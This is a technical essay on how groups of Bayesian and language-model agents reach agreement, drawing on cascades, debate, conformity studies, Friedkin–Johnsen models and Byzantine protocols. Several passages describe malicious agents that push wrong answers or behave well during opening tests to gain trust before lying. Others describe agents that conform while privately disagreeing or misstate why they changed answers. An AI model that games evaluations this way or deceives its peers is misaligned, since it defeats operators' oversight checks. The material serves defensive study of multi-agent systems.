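The proof starts with the set of all situations that Ann and Ben's common knowledge leaves open. Ann's estimate of the event's probability is the same in every one of these situations, so averaging over what she might have seen gives that number as the event's probability given the whole set. The same argument applies to Ben's estimate. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so their estimates must be equal.

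Aumann's agreement theorem requires each agent to know that the other started from the same prior and updates correctly, which is a demanding assumption. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people with the same information would always hold the same probabilities, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann noted that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree heartily. This might count against Harsanyi, or it might only mean that they suspect one another of systematic bias. The theorem also doesn't require the shared prior to be good, so two Bayesians who are both certain that a faulty ruler is accurate will agree on the wrong length.

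### Agreement without the evidence

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed how two Bayesians can reach common knowledge of their estimates by taking turns stating them. If each can have only finitely many possible pieces of information, they will end in agreement. This can take any number of steps, and in some cases both repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last step. But the estimate they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence.

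A LessWrong review of the paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die that the other cannot see, and want to know whether the numbers match. Whatever number each rolled, the chance that the other rolled the same one is 1/6. They therefore agree at once, and repeating "1/6" to each other will never change their estimates. If they told each other their numbers, they would know the answer.

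In another of the review's examples, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, picked at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin moves up to 94% because she may have seen the other flip, and they agree on that figure. If they had also said which flip they saw, they would have ended at 90% if they saw the same flip and at about 99% if they saw different ones. Any averaging rule would have left them both at 90% in either case.

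Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such gaps are rare, because with probability 1, stating estimates leads to the pooled answer in one step. In the dice example, if the dice were slightly uneven, with a different probability for each face, ranging from 16.4% to 17.0%, Alice's exact estimate would reveal her number. This works only if agents report exact estimates and the listener can decode them. An agent that rounds to whole percentages would say 17% for most of the faces, and the rolls would stay hidden.

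Even an exact estimate can leave out how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people begin with no idea how a coin is weighted. Someone who has seen a single head should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only "2/3" doesn't know how much to revise their own estimate.

### Cascades

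Agents that see only one another's choices can do much worse. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled people who choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees everyone's earlier choices but not their signals. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

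The first person follows their signal. The second person follows their own signal if it matches the first person's choice, and otherwise flips a coin. If the first two chose alike, their choices outweigh the third person's signal, so the third person copies them whatever that signal is. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and copies too, as does everyone after. This run of copying is called an *informational cascade*. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

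With p = 0.7, both of the first two choose wrongly if both signals are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or if only the first is wrong and the second person's coin flip goes the wrong way (0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.105). That makes 0.195. The chance that they split is 0.21, in which case the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the cascade is eventually wrong is therefore

0.195 / (1 − 0.21) = 0.247.

These groups settle on the right option about 75% of the time, however many people join, while one person alone is right 70% of the time. If 25 people with such signals had shared them and followed the majority, they would have been right 98% of the time.

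Everyone in the model reasons correctly, and nobody wants to conform. People still receive signals that could correct a wrong cascade, but those signals no longer affect anyone's choice. A thousand identical choices in a row therefore support odds of only about 3 to 1, the same as the first two did. This also makes cascades fragile, because if someone publishes one more signal that points the other way, the next person whose own signal agrees with it will break the run.

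### Debate among language models

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over a few rounds. Du, Li and colleagues brought the method to wide attention in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). These systems usually end with a vote or a shared answer, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the discussion or from having several answers to choose from.

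*Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of a group's gain in accuracy to voting. It models debate as a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. Agents change their answers, but on average as many switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The copying rule behind memetic drift leaves the expected share of right answers unchanged, so a group that follows it can end up less accurate than if it had voted. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently. A majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. If they instead keep copying randomly chosen peers until they all agree, the final consensus is right only 60% of the time, because the expected share of right answers stays at 60% throughout.

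If discussion follows a martingale, a right answer is no more persuasive than an equally popular wrong one. Experiments on whether this holds for real models have so far given different results for different types of message.

### Shown a wrong majority

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing others give it. The study tested twelve open models that can read images, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In one task, the model saw a reference colour and had to say which of two squares, A or B, matched it. In the others, it compared line lengths or numbers of dots. The prompt then included up to ten replies from other participants, all of them wrong, such as "I think the answer is B".

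The experiment used only images that a model always got right on its own. When the prompt included wrong replies, every model became more likely to answer wrongly, and some answered wrongly almost every time. Most models' error rates rose steadily as the majority grew, while those of a few large models levelled off after three or four replies. People's error rates level off at a similar point, but at 30% to 40%.

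Models conformed much more when the other participants were unanimous. For Qwen2.5 32B on the colour task, replacing a fifth of the wrong replies with right ones markedly reduced the errors, and an even split almost removed them. Models also followed "scientists", "judges" and "policemen" more than unnamed participants, and "kids" and "chatbots" less. They conformed up to 60% more when the other participants were described as members of the model's own group rather than as outsiders, even when the group was named only by a letter.

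*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests that AI agents may conform more, not less, when the other members of their group are also AI. When models gave only an answer, they conformed 13.3% of the time to a majority with no stated identity, 17.4% to a majority on their own side of a division between AI and humans, and 11.8% to a majority on the other side. The last figure does not differ significantly from the first. How an orchestrating program describes the other agents may therefore change the result, in a direction that is hard to predict.

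Following a majority is sometimes reasonable, because an agent that is unsure of its own view should give weight to peers who may know better. Bellina and colleagues did find that models conformed more on harder images. But most models also conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer, which is hard to defend as good reasoning because being seen has no bearing on which square matches. Models that were initially more confident in the right answer were not consistently less likely to conform.

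The experiment could only show harm from peers' replies, because every model started with perfect accuracy. The replies contained no reasoning that the models could check, and the models had to answer with a single letter without working through the problem first. Dolan reported in August 2026 that the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed. The preprint shows that a wrong majority can override what these models see, but it does not show how often wrong majorities form in real groups.

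### Does a correct neighbour pull harder?

*Physics of Agents* tested groups whose members could be right or wrong at the start. In each discussion, 32 agents considered a competition mathematics problem with two possible answers. The researchers gave the agents different expertise by showing each one the worked solution to a different problem. In each of eight rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages and then answered again. Each message stated a position and one supporting reason. The experiment covered four models and 6,400 group discussions of mathematics.

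The majority's accuracy improved on average. With all four models, more groups went from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. The improvement was strong for GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Qwen but weaker for Llama.

To look for a cause, the researchers fitted a version of the magnet formula with separate strengths for neighbours who currently held the right answer and neighbours who held the wrong one. Adding up the fitted terms for friendly connections gives these totals:

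| Model | Pull of a correct neighbour | Pull of a wrong neighbour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.22 | 2.91 | 11% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 1.78 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.12 | 1.81 | 17% |

Correct neighbours had more influence than incorrect ones in every model, so the martingale does not describe these groups. The advantage is small, however. If an agent has only friendly neighbours and no leaning of its own, correct and incorrect neighbours influence it equally when 46% or 47% of them are correct. A correct minority of 30% would normally be outweighed by the incorrect majority.

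It is also uncertain that the neighbours cause the difference. Let an agent have a correct friends who each pull with strength T, and b wrong ones who each pull with strength F. Their combined pull toward the right answer is

Ta − Fb = ½(T + F)(a − b) + ½(T − F)(a + b).

The first term in the fitted formula represents ordinary majority-following. The second depends only on how many neighbours an agent has, and it pushes the agent toward the right answer whatever those neighbours believe. Agents that tended to correct themselves on a second look at the problem would produce much the same pattern, even if their neighbours' reasons had no effect. The formula includes each agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question, but that estimate may miss some of the model's knowledge. There is therefore stronger evidence that these groups moved toward the right answer than that good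 arguments caused the change.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Gao (2026) varied the messages directly in an October preprint, *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*. Groups of agents estimated how many workers each of three roles would need the following week. Each agent knew the normal workload and one private fact. The agents in each group exchanged messages for ten rounds, and the group's decision was the median estimate for each role. The experiment used six recent models, three from the GPT-5.6 family and three from Claude 5.5.

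Suppose the normal workload requires ten workers, and each of four agents knows of a different new contract that requires two more. Before any discussion, every agent estimates 12, so an average or a vote also gives 12. But with all four contracts, the correct number is 18. Gao's tasks included cases like this, where the right answer lay outside the range of the first estimates.

Agents sent their estimates with an explanation in one condition, only the numbers in another, and the numbers with a fixed sentence that contained no facts about the task in a third. Gao counted a decision as accurate if it was within one worker of the full-information answer for every role, and a group as agreeing if its members' estimates were within one worker of each other.

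When each fact stood on its own, the groups reached accurate decisions in 221 of 240 runs with explanations, 8 with numbers alone and 1 with the fixed sentence. An ideal reasoner could have recovered much of the information from the numbers by subtracting the normal workload from each estimate. With numbers alone, Claude Opus 5.5 groups agreed on the right answer in 8 of 40 runs, and groups of the other five models never did.

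A second task was harder because two agents' facts described the same contract in different units, and another fact cancelled a contract that someone else was counting. With explanations, the decision was accurate in 164 of 240 runs. With numbers alone it was accurate in 2, since a number does not reveal that two agents are counting the same thing. Taking the two tasks together shows how much the content of the messages changes what agreement is worth:

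| What the agents sent | Groups that agreed | Agreeing groups that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates with explanations | 323 of 480 | 312 (97%) |
| Estimates alone | 59 of 480 | 9 (15%) |
| Estimates with a fixed sentence | 2 of 480 | 0 |

Explanations also helped after the agent that wrote them had left the group. In further runs where one member left without notice, the remaining members agreed on an accurate answer in 41 of 48 cases if the departing member had sent explanations, and in 20 of 48 if it had sent only numbers.

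Groups that had the facts did not always agree on an accurate answer. On the harder task with explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups did so in all 40 runs and Opus groups in 38, but no other model's groups did so in more than 5. Many of the remaining groups had an accurate median while their members still disagreed, so pressing them for unanimity might not have improved accuracy.

The percentages come from eight versions of each task, repeated five times for each model, with all models at low reasoning effort. The fixed sentence was shorter than an explanation, so some of the benefit might come from the extra text. But when agents with explanations changed their estimates on the first task, 52% of the changes moved only toward an answer computed from the stated facts, and 4% moved only toward what their peers had said. Most of the rest moved toward both.

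### Telling reasons from votes

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they differ in what agents could learn from each other. In the Asch-style tests, every agent had already seen the whole image, so a peer's reply could add only that peer's opinion. In Gao's tasks, each agent had a fact that no other agent had, and shared it through its explanation. The mathematics groups fall in between. Their members all saw the same problem, but one agent could show another a step it had missed, and checking a step is often easier than finding it.

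Discussion therefore helps most when a message gives the receiver something it lacks and can use or check. When agents have the same evidence and send only answers, collecting the answers privately and voting preserves whatever independence the answers have. When agents have different evidence, a vote without discussion can be unanimous and wrong, as with the four agents who all said 12.

It is often unclear in advance whether discussion will favour the truth or only the majority. This can be tested on questions with known answers by comparing how often correct and incorrect minorities of the same size win over the group. Suppose that in groups of five, two agents start with one answer and three with another. If two correct agents win over the group in 45 of 100 discussions, while two incorrect agents do so in 20 of 100, the discussion favours the truth. If both figures are 20, the agents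 are responding only to how many of them hold each answer. Running the same groups again with the reasons deleted from the messages shows whether the reasons caused the difference or the agents would have moved toward the truth without them.

The comparison with voting also has to account for how much computation each method uses. Five agents that answer in three rounds produce fifteen answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote among fifteen separate answers rather than five.

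### Signs of bad convergence

If agents' first public answers match far more often than their private ones, the agents are copying each other before they have exchanged anything useful. Private answers are a better baseline than the match rate expected of independent agents, because real agents share errors. Five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time on a two-way question would all give the same answer only 17% of the time. When agents hold different facts, a log of which facts have appeared in the messages shows whether the group stopped too soon. In Gao's first task, only 37% of the groups with explanations had agreed on an accurate answer by the second round, compared with 92% by the tenth.

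Agents may also agree publicly while disagreeing privately. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed a position that others appeared to support. After the discussion, the agents underestimated that opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Some conformed even when their prompts didn't include a goal of fitting in or a claim about what others thought. Asking each agent for a private answer after the discussion can reveal this hidden disagreement.

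A group can lose right answers during discussion even when its overall accuracy rises. Suppose its vote is right on 70 of 100 test questions before discussion and on 72 afterwards. It may have corrected two mistakes, or corrected twelve and changed ten right answers to wrong ones. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of every round. Of the 193 groups with explanations that reached an accurate decision at some point on Gao's harder task, 37 later lost it at least once, although some recovered.

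The agents' own accounts of why they changed their answers are a poor substitute for that record. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) asked older models to explain answers on which they had conformed. Qwen2-72B tended to deny that the other agents had influenced it. Llama3-70B admitted this more readily, but in one case it reasoned correctly and still chose a wrong answer, so it is worth checking whether an agent's final answer matches its reasoning.

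Agents can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Physics of Agents* measured conviction by asking each agent the same question five times per round. An agent that split its answers three to two scored 0.04, and one that gave the same answer every time scored 1. Average conviction rose in every setting, including on mathematics problems, where accuracy also improved, and on political statements with no correct answer, where the groups drifted to the right for three of the four models.

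Discussion can justify more confidence, as it did for Abigail and Benjamin when each might have seen a different flip. Test questions show whether the added confidence is justified. Suppose agents are 70% confident on average before a discussion and are right 70% of the time. If they are 95% confident afterwards but right only 72% of the time, they have treated one another's agreement as stronger evidence than it was.

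## Tying the group's agreement to an outside standard

Agents that only talk to one another can pool what they know, but they can't discover an error they all share. To do that, they need continuing input that depends on the fact in question or on what the principal intended. This input can come from an agent that already has the right answer or from a steady flow of measurements. Protocols for faulty machines only stop bad members from corrupting the information that the others have.

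### Holding one agent at the truth

The three agents that measured the rod averaged their way to 6. Suppose that agent 1, which started at the true length of 10, now keeps its estimate whatever it hears, while the others go on averaging with the same weights. Agent 3 listens only to itself and agent 2, so it comes to rest only when it matches agent 2. Agent 2 then rests where

x₂ = 0.2 × 10 + 0.6x₂ + 0.2x₂,

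which gives x₂ = 10. All three agents end at the true length, and the starting estimates of 4 and 6 have no effect on the result.

Agreement takes longer than before. After ten rounds, agents 2 and 3 are at 8.7 and 8.2, whereas the original group had nearly agreed by then. The weight given to agent 1 affects only the speed. If agent 2 gave it a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2 and added the difference to its own weight, the others would still reach 10, but their error would take about 170 rounds to shrink tenfold instead of 18.

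If we also hold agent 3 at 4, agent 2 settles where x₂ = 0.2 × 10 + 0.6x₂ + 0.2 × 4, which gives x₂ = 7. The group never agrees, and agent 2 ends up at a length that nobody measured. If it gave agent 1 three times as much attention as agent 3, it would settle at 8.5. Its final position depends on how it divides its attention between agents 1 and 3, regardless of which one is right.

A single agent whose opinion is fixed prevails in the same way even if it is wrong. In groups that follow majorities, a fixed minority must reach a certain size before it can move the rest, but in a connected group whose members average their opinions, one fixed agent is enough.

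This method requires someone to know which agent to trust. An operator who knows that agent 1 is right about the rod could ask it and ignore the others. A fixed agent is more useful when it is an authority on only part of the problem, as a price database would be in a group that plans purchases.

### Partly stubborn agents

Most agents are neither fixed nor entirely open to persuasion. In the model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, each agent keeps returning part of the way to its starting view:

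xᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − γᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

The sum is DeGroot's weighted average, and γᵢ is agent i's *stubbornness*. At γᵢ = 0 the agent follows DeGroot's rule, and at γᵢ = 1 its opinion is fixed.

Even slight stubbornness has a large effect because it acts in every round. If agent 1 stays at 10 and agents 2 and 3 have γ = 0.1, their estimates settle at 7.63 and 7.28. Agent 1's view has 56% of the weight in agent 2's final estimate and 44% in agent 3's. These weights don't depend on whether agent 1 is right, so stubbornness that limits the influence of a confident liar also limits the influence of the only member that knows the answer.

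The fixed agent's influence also depends on who hears whom. Suppose that every other agent has γ = 0.1, gives half of its weight to its own current view and divides the rest equally among the agents it hears. If everyone hears everyone, the fixed agent accounts for 47% of the others' average final view in a group of six, but only 4% in a group of 100. If the fixed agent is instead the hub of a star, the only agent that the others hear, it accounts for 82% of their views in a group of any size. A fixed agent therefore has the most influence at the hub, whether it is a reliable source or an attacker.

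*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested this model on groups of four to eight language-model agents that answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. One agent in each group was instructed to defend a wrong answer. The others first answered alone, then read their neighbours' messages and reported a probability for each option. Across six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the Friedkin–Johnsen equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these probabilities.

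Equations fitted only to the earlier rounds still predicted the last three well, accounting for 77% to 97% of the variation. This is a fairly easy test, because such groups usually settle within ten rounds and change little near the end. The fits also describe discussions that had already begun, so predicting a new group's discussion would require knowing its members' stubbornness and attention beforehand.

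The attacker's position had the effect that the model predicts. On questions that groups of six got right without an attacker, the attacker turned 65% of the other agents from a right answer to a wrong one when it was the hub of a star, 33% when every agent heard every other, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star. Many practical systems are stars, with one orchestrating agent at the hub that relays everything.

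Abedini and colleagues' defence against an attacker uses questions with known answers as the outside standard. The system's owner sometimes asks one of these questions, scores the answer each agent gave before hearing its peers, and tells the group to give less weight to agents that did badly. With ten such questions at the start, the attacker's success rate fell from 22% to 3% in groups of Qwen3-235B agents and from 19% to 2% in groups of GPT-5 mini agents.

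An attacker that answered the opening questions correctly, earned a high score from the owner and then started lying could exploit the defence. Its success rate rose to 61% with Qwen and 83% with GPT-5 mini, far above the rates without any defence. When the owner kept testing at random moments, the rates fell to 8% and 35%. The 35% for GPT-5 mini is still higher than the 19% that an ordinary attacker achieved against undefended groups of the same model, so a good reputation can do harm even when the owner keeps revising it.

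### A continuing flow of evidence

A group doesn't need a member that already knows the answer if its members keep observing the world. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, combined DeGroot's averaging with a stream of private signals. In each round, an agent receives a new signal, updates its own belief by Bayes' rule, and then averages the result with its neighbours' latest beliefs:

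new belief = aᵢᵢ × (own belief, updated on the new signal) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × (neighbour j's belief).

The weights add up to 1. The rule is "non-Bayesian" because agents don't work out where their neighbours' beliefs came from.

Suppose the rod is 10 long, but two agents start out thinking 10 and 6 are equally likely. Agent 1 has a gauge that reads "long" 80% of the time if the length is 10 and 20% of the time if it is 6. Agent 2 has no gauge. Each agent gives equal weight to its own belief and the other's. When the gauge first reads "long", Bayes' rule raises agent 1's probability that the length is 10 to 80%, and averaging with agent 2's 50% lowers it to 65%. After a second "long", agent 1 is at 69%, and agent 2, which has now averaged its 50% with agent 1's earlier 65%, is at 57.5%. The gauge will sometimes read "short", but in the long run both agents become certain that the length is 10.

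Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that all agents learn the truth with probability 1 under four conditions:

- Every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries.
- Every agent gives some weight to its own signals.
- At least one agent starts with some belief in the truth.
- For every false possibility, at least one agent receives signals that can distinguish it from the truth.

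No agent needs to be able to identify the truth alone. If one can rule out 4 and another can rule out 6, everyone eventually rules out both. Each agent averages its neighbours' beliefs into its own, so its belief in a false possibility can fade completely only if theirs does too. An agent whose signals contradict that possibility can't go on believing in it, so its neighbours must also stop believing in it, then their neighbours, until everyone has.

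This result is stronger than Golub and Jackson's result for DeGroot's model, which requires the group to keep growing and each agent's share of the influence to shrink toward zero. Here two agents are enough, and the most influential agent can be the worst informed, because new evidence eventually outweighs both the starting views and the influence weights.

A fixed agent breaks the first condition, because no other agent can influence it. Even one fixed agent can keep the whole group from being sure of the truth, however good the evidence. Suppose agent 2 stops listening and stays at 50%, while agent 1 gets a perfect gauge. Each reading takes agent 1 to 100%, but averaging with agent 2 then brings it back to 75%, where it ends every round. If agent 1 ignored agent 2, it would know the length after one reading.

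The method also takes more work than discussion. Agents have to keep collecting evidence, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long learning will take. The signals must also be new in each round. A language model that rereads one document as if it were new evidence each time will become certain of whatever the document supports. New search results, test runs or measurements would qualify if they don't all trace back to the same source. If the agents are trying to learn the goal a principal intended, the evidence could be the principal's reactions to successive pieces of work.

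### When every agent has the same blind spot

The fourth condition fails if there is a false possibility that no agent's signals can distinguish from the truth. *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning* (Molavi and Jadbabaie) proves that no agent in a connected group then becomes certain of the truth, provided at least one agent initially gave that false possibility a nonzero probability. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri, 2020) shows that beliefs still converge to a consensus in networks that stay well enough connected, even when the evidence cannot identify the truth.

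Accurate predictions do not reveal the problem either. In one of Jadbabaie and colleagues' examples, two agents each see heads or tails in every round. Their coins always match in one state of the world and always differ in the other. Each agent sees heads half the time in both states, so it cannot distinguish them from its own coin. The two come to agree, and they correctly predict that heads will appear half the time, but they never learn which state they are in. They could identify the state by comparing their coins from a single round, but the rule has them exchange beliefs rather than signals.

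The ruler that reads 2 too low is a more familiar blind spot. A rod of length 10 measured with that ruler gives the same readings as a rod of length 8 measured with an accurate one. If the agents allow for both possibilities, no number of readings with the same ruler will tell them which is true. If they are sure the ruler is accurate, the theorem fails for a different reason, since it assumes that every agent knows how its signals depend on the truth. In both cases, the agents need to measure with a different instrument.

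### Protocols for faulty members

So far every agent has reported its view honestly to its neighbours, but a broken or malicious machine may tell different members different things. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) asked when the working machines can still agree. Each machine holds a private value, such as a sensor reading, and all the working machines must end up with the same list of everyone's values. The list must show each working machine's real value, but the entry for a faulty machine can be anything, as long as it is the same on every list.

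Without signed messages, the working machines can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3m + 1 machines in total, where m is the largest number that may be faulty. More than two thirds must therefore work properly. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), explain the limit with a commander and two lieutenants, one of whom may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which of them is lying. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal and a loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives the order "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

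Adding a fourth member solves the problem. Suppose machine D is faulty and reports 10 to A, 10 to B and 4 to C. The three working machines exchange the values they received, so each has 10, 10 and 4 and records the majority value, 10. If D reports three different numbers, there is no majority, and all three record that D has no value. When A reports its own value, 10, B receives it from both A and C, so B can ignore whatever D reports as A's value. Tolerating m faults takes m + 1 rounds of messages.

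Digital signatures remove the two-thirds limit, because a faulty machine can no longer alter another machine's message undetected. The working machines can then compile a common list no matter how many of the others are faulty. If they then decide by majority vote, they still need to outnumber the faulty ones.

Like the validity conditions of other consensus protocols, these guarantees concern the members' inputs, not the truth. Lamport and colleagues say they don't try to define a bad plan. They argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, and that neither plan could then be called bad. This treats the loyal generals' opinion as the standard. If they all misjudge the enemy and favor a disastrous attack, they will all carry it out.

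Copies of a language model that all repeat the same myth also count as working members, so the protocol will reliably agree on their error. The protocol does guarantee a correct answer if more than two thirds of the members have the right answer and report it honestly, because it can then treat the others as faulty. That condition depends on how accurate the agents are and how often they err together, and the protocol cannot influence either.

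### How language-model agents manage

The classical results show that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that agents instructed to cooperate will behave like one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent started with a random number, and in every round it proposed a number with a short justification and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A result was *valid* if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

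Only 41.6% of 600 runs without any malicious agent reached valid consensus. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning the agents that malicious agents might be present, although none were, lowered the rate for Qwen3-14B from 75.4% to 59.1%. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, consensus became much rarer, even in the groups that satisfied the two-thirds condition.

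Most failures were timeouts, and the groups seldom stopped on an invalid result. This is reassuring for an operator who prefers no answer to a corrupted one. But the experiment can't show whether such groups keep a correct answer, because no number was better than any other. It also used only two fairly small models from one family. In De Marzo's experiments, much larger groups of other models easily agreed on one of two letters, so the difficulty of agreeing depends on the model and the task.

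Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that a simple classical filter helps agents agree. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B played a similar game against a varying number of malicious ones. Before each agent saw the latest proposals, the filter removed the highest and lowest, as many from each end as there were malicious agents. In one set of ten runs per condition, groups with two malicious agents agreed in one run without the filter and in all ten with it. With four malicious agents, they agreed in three runs without it and in all ten with it. Removing six proposals from each end, more than necessary, also produced agreement in every run, even when no agents were malicious.

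These malicious agents always pushed toward the ends of the scale, where the filter would catch them. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing moderate values. Anand and Pappas also count any unanimous result as valid, whether or not an honest agent had proposed that value.

In the rod example, such a filter removes the highest and lowest of 10, 4 and 6 and leaves 6, so the agents agree immediately but discard the only correct measurement. Three agents are too few for the classical guarantee, but a larger group would lose a lone correct value in the same way. Such a filter suits groups in which extreme values are usually faults, but is harmful where one member may have seen something the others missed.

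### A checking procedure

None of these methods is enough on its own, but an operator can combine their requirements into a series of checks. The order matters mainly at the start, because once agents have talked, nobody can recover what they would have said independently.

| Step | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect answers before any exchange | Agreement that comes from copying | Errors that the agents shared from the start |
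| 2. Include questions with known answers | Agents or groups that are often wrong | Errors on other kinds of question, and agents that behave well only when tested |
| 3. Vary the models and the evidence | Errors peculiar to one model or source, which appear as disagreement | Errors common to all of them |
| 4. Keep dissent on record | A right answer that the group dropped | Errors from which nobody dissented |
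| 5. Check the agreed answer against something outside the group | Wrong answers, whatever their cause | Faults in the check, and anything it doesn't cover |
| 6. Ask the agents again in isolation | Answers that agents give only because their peers do | False beliefs that agents have made their own |

In the first step, agents should not see a summary of earlier discussions either, because a summary can convey the group's opinion just as a message can. The operator still has to give less weight to agreement among these first answers, because errors that the agents share can make their answers match.

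The known questions in the second step should appear at random throughout the work, because an attacker could behave well during an opening test and misbehave afterwards. Ten questions are too few to judge an agent carefully, since one that is wrong 10% of the time will get all ten right in 35% of cases. It will get thirty right in only 4%. Someone also has to supply and maintain the answers, which may be expensive in the fields where people most want help from agents.

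In the third step, giving agents different evidence often helps more than using different models, since models from separate companies still share many errors. The theorem about continuing evidence suggests a practical test. The operator lists the main ways the answer could be wrong and asks, for each one, which agent would see something different if the answer were wrong in that way. For the rod, one entry on the list is "the ruler reads 2 too low". If all the agents use that ruler, none of them will notice, so one of them needs another instrument. The test can't help with errors that nobody thinks to list.

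A useful record of dissent includes why an agent disagreed and in which round it gave in. In the original rod example, the record would show that one agent had measured 10 and moved to 7.6 after hearing a single neighbour, which would be a good reason to measure again. If a filter removes extreme values, the operator should save them first. The record does not show who was right. A group under pressure to be unanimous may also express very little dissent, so letting it finish with a minority report helps.

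The fifth step is the only one that tests the agreed answer itself. The outside check might be a measurement, a program's test suite or a question to the principal. It is best to choose the check before the group answers, so that nobody picks one because the answer will pass it. If checking every answer is impractical, the operator can check a random sample, which should include unanimous answers.

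A check on intended goals must show the principal the consequences. The hospital manager might approve a plan to "shorten the waiting list" but reject it once she sees the names of the patients it would remove. The check must also be independent of the group's own sources. If the known answers in step 2 and the measurement in step 5 both came from the faulty ruler, a group that is wrong by 2 would pass both steps.

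When agents answer again in isolation, they should receive the facts that came up in the discussion but not the other agents' conclusions. Without those facts, they may abandon a correct answer, which makes their earlier agreement look like conformity. In the example of the four contracts, each agent alone would go back to 12 workers, although the group was right to say 18. If an agent has all the facts and still abandons the group's answer, it probably gave that answer because the majority did. If the agents have trained on one another, isolating them is not enough, because their peers' influence is now in their parameters. The operator then needs to put the same question and facts to a copy of each agent saved before the joint training.

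## Assessing proposals for mutual alignment

An outside check on a group's agreement works only if the checker stays outside the group. In many proposals for mutual alignment, people and the AI adapt to each other, so the people whose intentions would otherwise be the standard become part of the group. How much this matters depends on who belongs to the group, who adapts to whom, what signal comes from outside, and what counts as success.

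### Two parties that meet partway

Suppose a hospital manager wants to hold back no appointments each day for emergencies, and an AI that plans the schedule wants to hold back 10. In each round, the manager moves a fraction p of the way toward the AI's figure, and the AI moves a fraction q of the way toward hers. If h is her figure and a is the AI's, then

h(t+1) = h(t) + p(a(t) − h(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + q(h(t) − a(t)).

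This is DeGroot's averaging with two agents, and the influence weights are q/(p + q) for the manager and p/(p + q) for the AI. They therefore meet at

(q × 0 + p × 10) / (p + q).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, the AI does most of the adapting. After one round the manager is at 1 and the AI at 6, after three rounds they are at 1.75 and 3, and they eventually meet at 2. Only the ratio of p to q affects the meeting point. If both rates were ten times lower, they would still meet at 2. A person who barely changes in any one conversation can therefore end up just as far from her starting point if the conversations go on long enough. One-way alignment is the case p = 0, in which the AI moves all the way to the manager's position.

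Her move from 0 to 2 can be interpreted in two ways. If she knew the consequences and really wanted no appointments held back, the AI has led her away from her goal. But perhaps she had overlooked emergencies, and would want 8 appointments held back if she saw what happens without them. In that case she has learned something and her error has fallen from 8 to 6, while the AI's error has grown from 2 to 6 because it gave up most of what it had right. The figures change in the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from a log of them which one occurred.

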